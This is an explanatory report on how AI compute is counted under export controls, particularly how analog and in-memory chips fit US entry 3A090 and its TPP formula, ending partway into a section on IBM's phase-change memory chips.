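# Analog and In-Memory AI Chips and the Definitions That Count Operations

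## How AI compute is counted, and how analog and in-memory chips calculate

Training and running a neural network both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The tables hold the model's weights, the values that training adjusts, and a current language model has billions of them. Most of this work happens on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar digital chips, which keep the weights in memory and fetch them over wires to separate circuits that multiply them. Analog and in-memory chips do the same multiplication in other ways. Some use electric currents that add up where wires join, or light that dims as it crosses an optical component. Others place small digital circuits in or beside the memory, so that the weights barely move.

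Export controls, AI laws and treaty proposals often measure AI computation by counting arithmetic operations. This is fairly straightforward on a digital chip, because an engineer can identify the circuit that multiplies and count how often it runs. An analog chip calculates with electric current, so someone has to decide how many multiplications the current in a wire counts as.

### Why regulators count operations

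Counting operations is attractive largely for practical reasons. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that models trained with more operations tend to make fewer errors, that models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can pose greater risks. A developer can estimate the count before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Because operations cost money, a high threshold exempts small firms.

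Heim and Koessler concede that the count is a crude proxy for risk, and that better algorithms keep lowering the number of operations needed for a given capability. They want regulators to use it as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely. They also think it is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts the operations generally gets a weaker model.

"Compute" can mean either a total number of operations or a rate. A training-run threshold, such as the EU AI Act's figure of 10^25, limits the total number of operations that go into one model. A chip threshold limits how many operations one chip can perform each second. Engineers write FLOP for a total of floating-point operations and FLOPS for a rate. In Heim and Koessler's example of how the two relate, an Nvidia A100 GPU, rated at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a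 week. At that rate, about 53,000 A100s would perform 10^25 operations in a week. This assumes that every chip runs at its rated peak, which never happens in real training.

Some proposals use both quantities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments might pause AI development, mentions 10^20 FLOPS as a limit on a cluster of chips and 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling on a training run. A cluster running at its 10^20 FLOPS limit would reach the training ceiling in about 28 hours. The total number of operations used in training roughly indicates what the finished model might be able to do, while the cluster's peak speed indicates who has the equipment to train one.

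### From one multiplication to a chip's score

The basic step in AI computation is the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum (D = A × B + C). Multiplying an m × n matrix by a vector takes m × n MACs. By industry convention, one MAC counts as two operations. Datasheets give a chip's speed in TOPS (tera-operations per second, where tera means 10^12), or in TFLOPS if the numbers are floating-point.

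Speed alone is a poor basis for comparing chips, because multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes much less circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit numbers. The US export-control agency therefore weights speed by bit length. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the formula for total processing performance (TPP):

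TPP = 2 × (peak tera-MACs per second) × (bit length of the operation)

An exporter adds this up over all the processing units on the chip. The accompanying notes settle most of the obvious quarrels:

- The rate is the theoretical maximum, and the notes take that to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims.
- The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication, so a circuit that multiplies a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit input scores as an 8-bit circuit.
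- If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP is the one that matters.
- Many chips can skip zeros in "sparse" matrices and advertise a higher speed for it. Where a chip handles both kinds, only the speed on dense matrices goes into the score.

Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* lists the speed of Nvidia's H200 GPU as 989.5 TFLOPS at 16 bits. That figure already counts each MAC as two operations, since it corresponds to about 495 trillion MACs per second. The H200's TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. The main chip threshold in the 2025 text is 4,800, which a chip can reach with 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits or 600 TOPS at 8 bits. A chip that doubles its speed each time the bit length halves has the same TPP at each length.

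Performance density is TPP divided by chip area. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors (the three-dimensional kind used in advanced manufacturing) count toward that area, so a chip made entirely with older planar transistors has no area to divide by.

TPP is now also used to regulate data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the threshold is a combined 12 million TPP at one site or across linked sites, which is equivalent to 758 H200s. If nobody can state a chip's TPP, it is hard to apply either this threshold or the one for single chips.

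### Why moving the weights is the expensive part

Fetching a number from memory can take far more energy than multiplying it. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, report that one 64-bit read from DRAM, the working memory outside the processor, uses 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. An arithmetic operation on the chip uses a few picojoules. These figures are for a manufacturing process of about 45 nanometres, which is many generations old, so they can't be assumed to hold for a 2026 chip. Patel and Singh claim that the gap has not shrunk in step with improvements in logic.

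Fetching data from memory also takes time. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the memory, rose 17-fold.

How much this hurts depends on how often the chip reuses each number it fetches. Engineers call the ratio of operations to bytes fetched the arithmetic intensity, I, and estimate a chip's attainable speed with the roofline model:

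attainable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is peak arithmetic speed and B is memory bandwidth. The H200 has a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, and its P/B is about 206 operations per byte. Work that does fewer operations per byte leaves arithmetic circuits idle. The TPP score reflects the speed a user gets when the work exceeds this ratio, because the circuits then stay busy.

A language model answers a request in two stages that fall on opposite sides of this line. In prefill it reads the whole prompt in parallel, so each weight that arrives from memory serves many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Training also processes many tokens in parallel, using long batches of text. Arithmetic speed usually limits both prefill and training. In decode the model writes its answer one token at a time and rereads its weights for each one. For a single user with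 16-bit weights, that is about one operation per byte, far below 206, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. For Qwen3, an open-weight model, *FengHuang* (2025) puts the data traffic per operation roughly 100 times higher in decode than in prefill.

The rule has exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), a design for separate prefill and decode chips, shows that prefill becomes more limited by bandwidth when prompts are very short or very long. It also shows that decode becomes more limited by arithmetic when a server handles many users in one batch, because each fetched weight is used for all of them. Batching helps less with the key-value cache, the model's stored record of the conversation so far, because each user has a separate one. Patel and Singh conclude that the part of decode that reads this cache stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size.

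For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes at a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000. A model's weights stay constant while it serves users, so the designer of an in-memory chip can leave them in one place and do the calculations there. But the cache grows with every token, so a chip suited to storing fixed numbers needs another way to handle it.

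US officials already consider memory bandwidth in one part of the export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips below 21,000 TPP, but only if their total DRAM bandwidth is also below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, at 20,800 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes per second, is just under both limits.

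### The hardware families

The chip families below are all designed to shorten the distance weights travel to the multiplier, or to make the multiplication itself more efficient. They differ in where they store the weights and in whether they still calculate digitally.

| Family | Where the weights sit | What does the multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Digital compute-in-memory | In memory cells inside the computing array, often SRAM (fast on-chip memory) | Digital logic beside the cells, with digital adders |
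| Analog compute-in-memory | In the memory cells, for example as conductances | The cells themselves, through current or charge; shared wires add the results |
| Processing-in-memory (PIM) | In the banks of a memory chip, usually DRAM | Small digital processors next to the banks |
| Photonic processors | Typically in the settings of optical components, which electronics load from ordinary memory | Light, as its intensity or phase changes on the way through; detectors help with the adding |
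| Chips with fixed weights | In the chip's wiring or read-only cells, from the day of manufacture | Digital circuits built around those particular weights |

Ma and Patterson complain that researchers use "processing-in-memory" both for designs with the processor on the memory die and for designs with it on a separate die nearby. They reserve the term for the first kind. A processor on the memory die gets more bandwidth per watt, but it has slower logic and a tight limit on heat, and programmers must split the model into pieces small enough for single memory banks. Ma and Patterson prefer the separate die for data centres. Patel and Singh are more hopeful about the whole group, including near-memory designs, and call it the most promising near-term response to the memory problem. They do not think photonic chips are ready for production at frontier scale.

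The important distinction for counting operations is between digital and analog chips. Digital compute-in-memory, PIM and fixed-weight chips contain logic that multiplies and adds in discrete steps, so an engineer can count MACs even if the circuits are in an unusual place. Analog compute-in-memory and most photonic processors contain an analog matrix engine, a circuit that multiplies using a physical quantity such as current, charge or light.

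### A crossbar column, worked through

The most common picture of an analog matrix engine is the crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each device stores a weight as its conductance, which describes how easily current flows through it and is measured in siemens. Voltages on the horizontal wires represent the inputs.

Take one vertical wire with two devices on it. The first has a conductance of 1 microsiemens and receives 0.1 volts. The second has 2 microsiemens and receives 0.2 volts. Ohm's law makes the current through each device equal to conductance times voltage:

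- first device: 1 µS × 0.1 V = 0.1 µA
- second device: 2 µS × 0.2 V = 0.4 µA

By Kirchhoff's current law, the total current flowing into a junction equals the total flowing out, so the vertical wire carries 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 microamperes. That is the dot product of the weights (1, 2) and the inputs (0.1, 0.2). A digital chip would use two MACs to calculate it, usually counted as four operations. The crossbar can be counted as performing the same operations, though it contains no multiplier and runs no instructions.

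With more vertical wires, the same voltages drive all of them at once, so the grid multiplies a whole matrix by a vector in one step. The weights stay in their devices. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers commonly store a signed weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices. Converters at the edges of the grid turn digital inputs into voltages (DACs) and output currents back into digital numbers (ADCs), which uses energy and chip area. Noise in the devices limits how exact the result can be.

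A crossbar with 256 rows and 256 columns that delivers a result every 100 nanoseconds performs the equivalent of 65,536 MACs each time, or about 1.3 TOPS. Calculating its TPP also requires a bit length, which a conductance does not have. An engineer could use the resolution of the input converter, or the number of conductance levels that can be told apart through the noise. The array scores about 10.5 at 8 bits and 5.2 at 4 bits, so the choice of convention can double the score with no change to the hardware. Both scores are far below 4,800, which would take about 460 such arrays working in parallel at the 8-bit score.

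### What frontier use requires

Frontier use means training the strongest current models or serving them to users at scale. A laboratory demonstration can be a real achievement and still be very far from either. The gap is easiest to judge from training compute, model size, numerical precision and memory capacity.

Patel and Singh give 3.1 × 10^23 operations for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 6.3 × 10^24 for Llama 3 70B. The Llama figure comes from a rule of thumb that multiplies six operations by the number of weights and the number of training tokens, here 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion. One H200 at peak speed would take about 200 years to do that many operations. The 1.3-TOPS crossbar would take about 150,000 years, and it would also have to change its weights at every training step.

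The only public estimate of training compute for GPT-4, released in 2023, is around 10^25 operations, which OpenAI has not confirmed. No published estimate was found for the closed models of 2026. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and three more years at that pace from 10^25 would give roughly 6 × 10^26. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a large factor. Still, a chip that falls short of the older published figures is even further from the current ones.

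The more weights a model has, the more memory it needs. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B occupies 140 gigabytes, which nearly fills the 141 gigabytes on an H200 GPU. Patel and Singh note reports of frontier models with a trillion weights or more, and a trillion weights take 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because all the experts have to stay loaded. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, uses 12.9 billion weights per token but has to store 46.7 billion.

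An in-memory chip that cannot hold a whole model must either split it with many other chips or keep reloading weights, and reloading brings back the memory traffic that in-memory computing was meant to avoid. Cerebras and Groq both began with chips that used only on-chip SRAM, and Ma and Patterson report that both later had to add external DRAM.

Precision is the subtlest of the tests. Low precision alone does not disqualify a chip, since GPTQ, a widely used compression method, reduces weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. The values passed between a model's layers are harder to compress. According to Patel and Singh, in language models above roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few fixed channels carry values around a hundred times larger than the rest, and plain 8-bit rounding then badly damages the output. Digital chips can process those channels separately at higher precision.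 An analog array must fit its inputs into a limited voltage range, so one very large value leaves little room to distinguish the small ones. An analog chip's good accuracy on a small image classifier is therefore weak evidence that it will run a large language model accurately.

### How a chip can escape a definition

An operation-count definition can miss a chip in three ways, each of which needs a different fix. The text may not cover the chip, its operations may be impossible to count, or its count may be low even though the chip is useful.

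Whether a rule covers a chip depends on the rule's wording. The main US chip threshold, in its 2025 text, applies to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units". A chip with none falls outside the threshold however fast it is, and legislators can change that only by changing the wording. Rules also sometimes plainly cover chips that are no use for frontier work.

Problems with counting a chip's operations are harder to fix by rewording a definition. The TPP formula needs a peak MAC rate and a bit length, and as the crossbar shows, an analog chip can lack a clear bit length. In practice, a manufacturer that advertises a TOPS figure gives the regulator much of what the calculation needs, while one that advertises only tokens per second does not.

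This problem affects training-run thresholds less, because the total can be calculated in two ways. One multiplies the hardware's speed by its running time, as in the A100 example, so any uncertainty about the speed carries over to the total. The other calculates the total from the model, as the six-operations rule does, and gives the same answer on any hardware. A law that accepts the second method can cover a model trained with light or electrical currents without defining an optical operation.

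A useful chip with a low operation count is a difficult case because the definition applies and the count is correct. Heim and Koessler's argument that evasion reduces capability concerns training, and it does not apply to a chip that only runs finished models. A hypothetical chip with the H200's memory bandwidth and capacity but only 4.8 TFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic would match the H200's speed in decode for a single user, at one operation per byte. Its TPP would be about 77, compared with the H200's 15,832. The chip would be impractical for training and slow at reading long prompts, and the H200 would be much faster once a server batched many users.

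## The US chip rule that named analog hardware in 2022 and dropped it in 2023

The main US chip threshold is entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which covers goods that exporters may need a licence to ship. In the first version of the entry, released on October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave analog hardware its own paragraph and its own method of counting operations, and named memristors, photonics and spiking circuits. The agency removed that paragraph when it rewrote the entry a year later.

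Since 2023, the entry has not covered purely analog chips, because it now requires at least one "digital processing unit". But most analog AI chips also contain some digital circuits, and the text is unclear about how much of their arithmetic counts.

### What the 2022 text covered

The 2022 entry covered a chip only if it met two conditions. One was a combined transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second over all inputs and outputs, which the chip either had or could be programmed to reach. Traffic with volatile memory such as DRAM did not count, so the condition mostly measured how fast a chip could exchange data with other processors. This speed matters for training because developers spread a large model over many chips that constantly pass results to each other.

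The other condition concerned arithmetic, and a chip could meet it in any of four ways:

- **a.1:** digital processors that execute machine instructions, if their bit length times their TOPS came to 4,800 or more.
- **a.2:** digital "primitive computational units" that calculate without taking part in executing instructions, with the same formula and limit.
- **a.3:** analog, multi-value or multi-level units, if their TOPS times 8 came to 4,800 or more.
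- **a.4:** any combination of these whose scores added up to 4,800.

Paragraph a.3 uses 8 in place of a bit length because an analog voltage doesn't have one. In effect, the agency treated every analog unit as an 8-bit circuit. That multiplier is too high for a noisy array with only 16 distinguishable levels (4 bits) and too low for an unusually precise one. But every exporter uses the same multiplier, and nobody has to measure noise.

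The agency defined a primitive computational unit very broadly, as anything with at least one input, at least one output and "zero or more modifiable weights". Each of these could be an analog signal level or a digital number. Its examples included ordinary MAC units and floating-point units, but also analog multipliers and processing units that use:

- memristors, which are devices whose resistance can be set and then stays put;
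- spintronics or magnonics, which work with magnetic states and magnetic waves;
- photonics or non-linear optics;
- analog or multi-level memory.

The list also included spiking units, which signal in brief pulses somewhat like nerve cells. It appears to have covered nearly every analog approach to AI.

Although the 2022 entry named analog hardware, its 600-gigabyte-per-second condition meant that in practice it would have covered only analog hardware built to work in large clusters. An in-memory chip keeps its weights in place and sends out only results, so it may not need very fast links. A chip with a thousand crossbars and 100 gigabytes per second of input and output fell outside the entry, whatever its score under a.3.

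### The 2N − 1 count

To calculate TOPS for a circuit that runs no instructions, the agency had to define an operation. Under the formula it chose, a primitive unit performs 2N − 1 operations whenever it updates an output based on N inputs.

The agency counted each modifiable weight as an input, so for a dot product of n inputs and n weights, N is 2n and the total is 4n − 1 operations. The textbook count has the same form but is about half as large, because n multiplications and n − 1 additions make 2n − 1 operations.

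The crossbar from the previous section has 256 rows and 256 columns and produces a new result every 100 nanoseconds. Each column produces one output from 256 voltages and 256 stored weights, so N is 512.

- operations per output: 2 × 512 − 1 = 1,023
- operations per update: 256 × 1,023 = 261,888
- operations per second: 261,888 × 10 million, or about 2.62 TOPS
- score under a.3: 2.62 × 8, or about 21

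A chip would need 230 such crossbars to reach 4,800, along with the fast links.

The drafters probably didn't want this result, because the formula produces odd counts in other cases too. If a manufacturer fixes the weights permanently, they are no longer modifiable, so N drops to 256 and the score halves, though the chip does the same calculation. An ordinary digital MAC unit, which is on the agency's list of primitive units, has three inputs (A, B and C), so the formula gives it five operations where datasheets count two. Many crossbars store a signed weight as a pair of conductances, and the text doesn't specify whether the pair counts as one weight or two.

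The agency also told exporters in the same notes to assume the highest speed in the manufacturer's brochure. Brochures follow the two-operations convention, so an exporter of an analog chip could get about 10.5 per crossbar from the brochure or 21 from the formula, and could defend either figure.

### Why the agency rewrote the entry

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) received 43 relevant public comments on its 2022 rule, several of which criticized how the rule counted operations. One commenter pointed out that neither the agency nor the industry had a consistent definition of "operations", and another asked for a formula. A third worried that "bit-manipulation operations", a phrase in the notes, could cover almost any kind of data processing, including that done by routers and switches. The agency agreed that the TOPS calculation was ambiguous. It considered compiling a practical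 guide with its industry advisory committee on information systems, but decided to simplify the text instead.

The revised rule took effect on November 17, 2023. It covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" whose total processing performance (TPP) reaches 4,800, or 1,600 with a high enough performance density. A less strict tier covers somewhat weaker chips. The agency removed the 2N − 1 formula, the definition of a primitive computational unit, the list that included memristors and photonics, and the multiplier of 8.

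The 2023 rule also dropped the 600-gigabyte condition. In its reply to a comment about how to calculate the transfer rate, the agency said it had kept the condition in the revised 3A090, but the printed entry does not contain it. The weaker entry 3A991 includes a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second.

The agency rewrote the entry to simplify it and to cover more chips. It had learned that some chips outside the 2022 entry could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. It described the new paragraphs as expanding the scope of control, which is correct for digital chips, but the new entry no longer covers purely analog chips. The agency does not mention analog, multi-level or photonic hardware in its explanation of the new entry or in its replies to comments about 3A090.

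The agency may have dropped analog hardware deliberately, perhaps because officials decided that no analog chip came near the limit and a special counting rule wasn't worth the trouble. It seems somewhat more likely that the agency dropped it by accident while simplifying the rule, because it left analog hardware in neighbouring entries. Entry 4A090, which covers computers that contain a 3A090 chip, still has a note that "computers" include hybrid and analog computers. The note has little effect, since the computer must contain a chip that meets the limit in 3A090.a, which applies only to chips with a digital processing unit.

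The 2023 text of entry 3A991 covers chips not listed elsewhere that reach 8 TOPS, whether or not they are digital and regardless of their bit length. Seven of the example crossbars would pass that threshold if their operations are counted in the conventional way. But 3A991 carries only anti-terrorism controls, which apply to countries such as Iran and North Korea but not to China.

### The wording since 2023

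In February 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security republished the whole entry with a correction to its licence table. It kept the phrase "one or more digital processing units" and a list of examples that includes "in-memory processors". The list dates from 2022, when the entry did cover analog in-memory chips, but it probably doesn't bring them in now. The agency introduces it as examples of "integrated circuits specified by 3A090", and a chip has to meet the conditions of the entry to be one of those. Digital compute-in-memory and processing-in-memory chips can meet them, so "in-memory processors" still has a meaning without analog chips.

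A later amendment, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), took effect on April 7, 2026 and only moved a deadline to the end of the year. The bureau also used the definition of TPP outside the entry, in its January 2026 policy of case-by-case review for some exports to China.

At least one other government has copied the US wording. A directive on AI chips from Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI (2025), uses the phrase "one or more digital processing units", the same thresholds and the same mention of in-memory processors. It also lacks the analog paragraph, which the US may have dropped by accident.

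| Type of chip | 2022 text | Text since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing-in-memory | a.1, as digital processors | Within the entry if the score is high enough |
| Digital compute-in-memory | a.1 or a.2 | Within the entry if the score is high enough |
| Analog or photonic matrix engine with no digital processing | a.3, at TOPS × 8 | Outside the entry |
| Analog matrix engine plus digital processing | a.4, with the scores added | Possibly within the entry; unclear whether the analog MACs count |

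Every chip in the 2022 column also needed the 600 gigabytes per second.

### Chips that are partly analog

The last row of the table matters most because an analog matrix engine is rarely a complete chip. A neural network applies other functions between its matrix multiplications, and designers usually build digital circuits for those functions. The chip also needs converters and a controller to order the steps.

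The agency does not define "digital processing unit" in the entry. The 2022 version referred to digital processor units "executing machine instructions". The 2023 version omits that qualifier, so a fixed digital circuit that scales or adds numbers may now qualify. A converter on its own probably doesn't, because it translates a number without calculating anything with it.

A small part of a chip can bring the whole chip under the entry. *A Growing Yard*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, reports that designers of general-purpose processors (CPUs) have been adding units for AI calculations, and that some CPUs now need export licences as a result. CSET thinks the agency probably never intended to control CPUs. Everyone can agree on how to count the added units' operations because the units are digital.

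It is not obvious that analog MACs count towards TPP. The argument for counting them is that the formula sums over "all processing units on the integrated circuit" and doesn't include the word "digital". In 2022 the agency also used "processing units" for circuits made of memristors or photonics. On this reading, the digital unit only determines whether the chip is within the entry, and if it is, everything on the chip that multiplies and accumulates counts towards TPP.

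One argument against counting analog units is that the agency removed the provision that added them to the total. A lawyer would ordinarily take that to mean that they no longer belong there. "All processing units" could also just be short for the digital processing units mentioned a few lines earlier. And the formula uses the bit length of the inputs, which a voltage and a conductance don't have.

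The literal wording slightly favours counting analog MACs, but an exporter who counts them then has to choose a bit length. The resolution of the input converter is easier to establish because it appears in the design. The number of distinguishable conductance levels is closer to what the array can do, but it can change as the devices age. Some designs send an 8-bit input as eight one-bit pulses instead of using finely graded voltages. Suppose each pulse takes 100 nanoseconds and the weights have 4 bits. The crossbar scores 5.2 if every pulse counts as a round of 4-bit MACs, but 1.3 if only complete 8-bit multiplications count, since those take 800 nanoseconds.

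For the original crossbar, which takes its whole input at once, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Score of one crossbar | Crossbars needed to reach 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 text, read literally | 21.0 | 230 |
| TPP at 8 bits | 10.5 | 458 |
| TPP at 4 bits | 5.2 | 916 |
| TPP with analog MACs excluded | 0 | No number is enough |

Consider­ing the same crossbars at a larger scale, a chip could combine 400 of them with a conventional digital accelerator that does 100 TOPS at 8 bits and has a TPP of 800 on its own. If the analog MACs count at 8 bits, the chip scores about 4,994 and is over the main limit. If they count at 4 bits, it scores about 2,897 and its treatment depends on its area. If the analog MACs don't count, it scores 800, below every limit in the entry. Under the 2022 text, it would have scored about 9,180, if it had the fast links.

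Because the rule relies on the speed that the manufacturer claims, a company that advertises 8-bit TOPS for its analog arrays will struggle to argue later that the arrays perform no countable operations.

The Bureau does not appear to have published any guidance on analog MACs. An exporter can ask it to classify a particular chip, but the answer is normally private, so it does not guide other exporters. The question could still come up under the January 2026 policy on exports to China, which requires exporters seeking case-by-case review to have an independent US laboratory confirm the chip's specifications, including TPP. For an analog chip, the laboratory would first have to choose a method for determining TPP.

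### Performance density and older manufacturing processes

A limit on single chips has an obvious weakness, which is that a buyer can order more chips that are each a little weaker. The agency added performance density in 2023 for this reason. A small chip that packs in a lot of arithmetic has a high density even if its TPP is modest. The thresholds, unchanged in 2025, are:

- **Upper tier (3A090.a):** TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
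- **Lower tier (3A090.b):** TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A chip that nobody designs or markets for data centres is exempt from both tiers as long as its TPP is below 4,800.

The density test makes the upper tier much wider than the 4,800 threshold alone would. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 must be larger than about 811 square millimetres to stay below a density of 5.92, which is close to the largest chip that factories can print in one piece. At a TPP of 1,600, the chip must be larger than about 270 square millimetres.

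These areas include only logic dies (single pieces of silicon) with non-planar transistors, in which the channel stands up as a fin or a similar structure. Foundries generally moved to fins around the 16- and 14-nanometre generations.

The technical note doesn't explain how to treat a chip made entirely on an older planar process, which has no area to divide by. The sensible reading is that such a chip has no performance density, so only the TPP limit of 4,800 applies. High density is a mark of advanced manufacturing, so it would be natural for the rule to spare older processes. But someone could argue that dividing by zero makes the density infinite, which would put every planar data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more in the upper tier. For the example crossbar counted at 8 bits, the limit is 458 arrays under the first reading and 153 under the second. Both figures assume that the chip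 has a digital processing unit and that its analog MACs count.

A package that combines planar and non-planar dies can fall in the upper tier, the lower tier or neither, depending on how the planar die is counted. Suppose a planar die of 300 square millimetres holds 100 analog crossbars and sits beside a non-planar digital die of 100 square millimetres with a TPP of 800. Counted at 8 bits, the crossbars add about 1,049, which brings the total TPP to about 1,849. The planar die's area is excluded, so the density is 1,849 / 100, or about 18.5, and the package is in the upper tier. If all 400 square millimetres counted, the density would be about 4.6 and the package would be in the lower tier. If the analog MACs don't count, it is in neither.

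The word "logic" could also cause trouble, because a designer might describe a die full of memory devices as a memory die even though it performs calculations. Its area would then not count, even if it used non-planar transistors.

### The foundry presumption

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a test that does not count operations, because the foundry that makes a chip may know its TPP only from the customer. Many designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, which has to decide whether it needs a licence to ship the finished chips. The bureau explained that customers may lie, contracts may prevent the foundry from analysing the design file, and performance can be hard to assess from that file anyway. A customer could also have the silicon packaged elsewhere into a more powerful product.

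In 2023 the agency told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that AI accelerators use. By 2025 officials had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits of 3A090.

The 2025 rule starts from a presumption. When a foundry, or a company that packages and tests chips for others, wants to export a logic chip made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip is a data-centre chip in the upper tier. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

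- An approved or authorized designer attests to the chip's TPP and performance density, and the figures put it outside the upper tier.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and certain other countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

For chips without HBM, the ceiling rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The first list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cerebras. Designers based in Taiwan and some allied countries can also count as authorized if they give the foundry information about their chips for its reports to the agency. The April 2026 amendment lets them do this until December 31, 2026, after which they have to apply for approval.

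Read literally, one paragraph of the note, as printed in February 2025, has foundries presume that advanced chips with *fewer* than 30 billion transistors are covered. The agency must have meant more than 30 billion, because its explanation a month earlier refers to chips exceeding that number.

A foundry knows which process it used and can find out how many transistors a package contains without deciding what counts as an operation, which makes the presumption attractive for unfamiliar hardware. If an analog chip made with an advanced process counts as a logic chip, the foundry has to treat it as covered until someone shows otherwise. A designer who takes the first route must then state a TPP for the analog part, which raises the questions about voltages and bit lengths again.

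The transistor routes avoid those questions, but they are far too lenient on analog chips. Thirty billion is a sensible ceiling for digital chips because a digital multiplier takes many transistors. A crossbar cell may need only one, to select it for programming. The 458 crossbars that reach a TPP of 4,800 at 8 bits have about 30 million cells in total, so at one transistor per cell they would use about a thousandth of the ceiling. Converters and digital circuits would add transistors, perhaps a great many, but the total would have to grow a thousandfold before the chip failed the test. The rule also lets a foundry estimate the number by multiplying the die's area by the typical transistor density of its process. That would overstate the number for an analog chip, but the foundry can use an estimate from the design file instead.

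If a chip passes the transistor test, the foundry no longer has to presume that 3A090 covers it, but the chip is still subject to 3A090 if its TPP is above the limit. The presumption never applies to an analog chip made with an older planar process.

### Chips designed or made in China

The rules discussed so far regulate exports, but a chip that a Chinese company designs and a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese customer never leaves China. The US still claims some authority over such chips through its foreign direct product rules. An item made abroad can require a US licence if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. In its 2025 account of the controls, the Bureau maintained that it is extremely hard to exceed the limits of 3A090 without US technology, software or tools. If so, the rules can apply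 to most advanced chips in the world.

These controls work best when a Chinese designer needs a foreign foundry. A foundry in Taiwan or South Korea is likely to obey because it has US equipment and a strong interest in keeping it. The 2022 rule also covers the step before manufacturing. If a company headquartered in China develops the technology for a 3A090 chip with certain US software, it needs a US licence to send that technology out of China, for example to a foundry. A foreign company that receives the design without a licence may not take any further action with it. But these provisions apply only to chips within 3A090 or a related entry, so a purely analog design does not trigger them.

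Restrictions on particular companies don't have this gap. The agency's Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. For some of them, the requirement also covers foreign-made items that are direct products of certain US technology, however many operations the items perform. In 2023 the agency placed 13 Chinese organisations involved in developing advanced chips under this kind of restriction. It announced 16 more additions to the list in January 2025, 14 of them under China. A foreign foundry that uses US tools could therefore need a licence to make an analog chip for one of these companies, even though the chip is outside 3A090.

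The claim is mostly theoretical when the factory is also in China. The 2022 licence requirement covers transfers within China as well as exports to it, so a Chinese factory that uses US equipment might need a US licence to deliver a covered chip to a local customer. US officials are unlikely to find out about such a delivery and even less likely to stop it. But they can restrict the factory's access to manufacturing equipment, parts for that equipment, and help from American citizens and companies. In reply to a comment about Chinese suppliers, the agency said its 2022 controls were directed at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies need and China does not make.

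Restricting chipmaking equipment works less well for analog chips than for GPUs. A competitive GPU needs an advanced process, which requires the equipment that the US restricts. An analog array gets its speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once in the memory itself, so a designer can build a useful one with an older planar process. In its 2023 replies, the agency wrote that it had not intended the 2022 rule to affect China's production of older-generation chips.

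## IBM's phase-change memory chips

IBM has published unusually complete measurements of two analog chips, so they are a good test of what an analog TOPS figure means in practice. Both chips store weights in phase-change memory, an alloy whose electrical resistance depends on how a heater last melted or crystallized it. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022; published in Nature Electronics in 2023) describes a chip that ran small image and text networks. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip with 34 memory arrays, or tiles. IBM designed both chips to run models that are already trained.

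### One layer's path through the 64-core chip

Le Gallo and colleagues ran an image-recognition network in which one layer has a 2,016-by-224 weight matrix. Each core of the chip holds up to 256 by 256 weights, so they split the matrix into eight pieces and put each on its own core.

The first job is to program the weights. The alloy conducts well when it is crystalline and badly when it is glassy, and a current pulse changes how much of it is glassy. The programming circuit scales each weight to a target conductance:

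target conductance = weight × (largest usable conductance / largest weight on the core)

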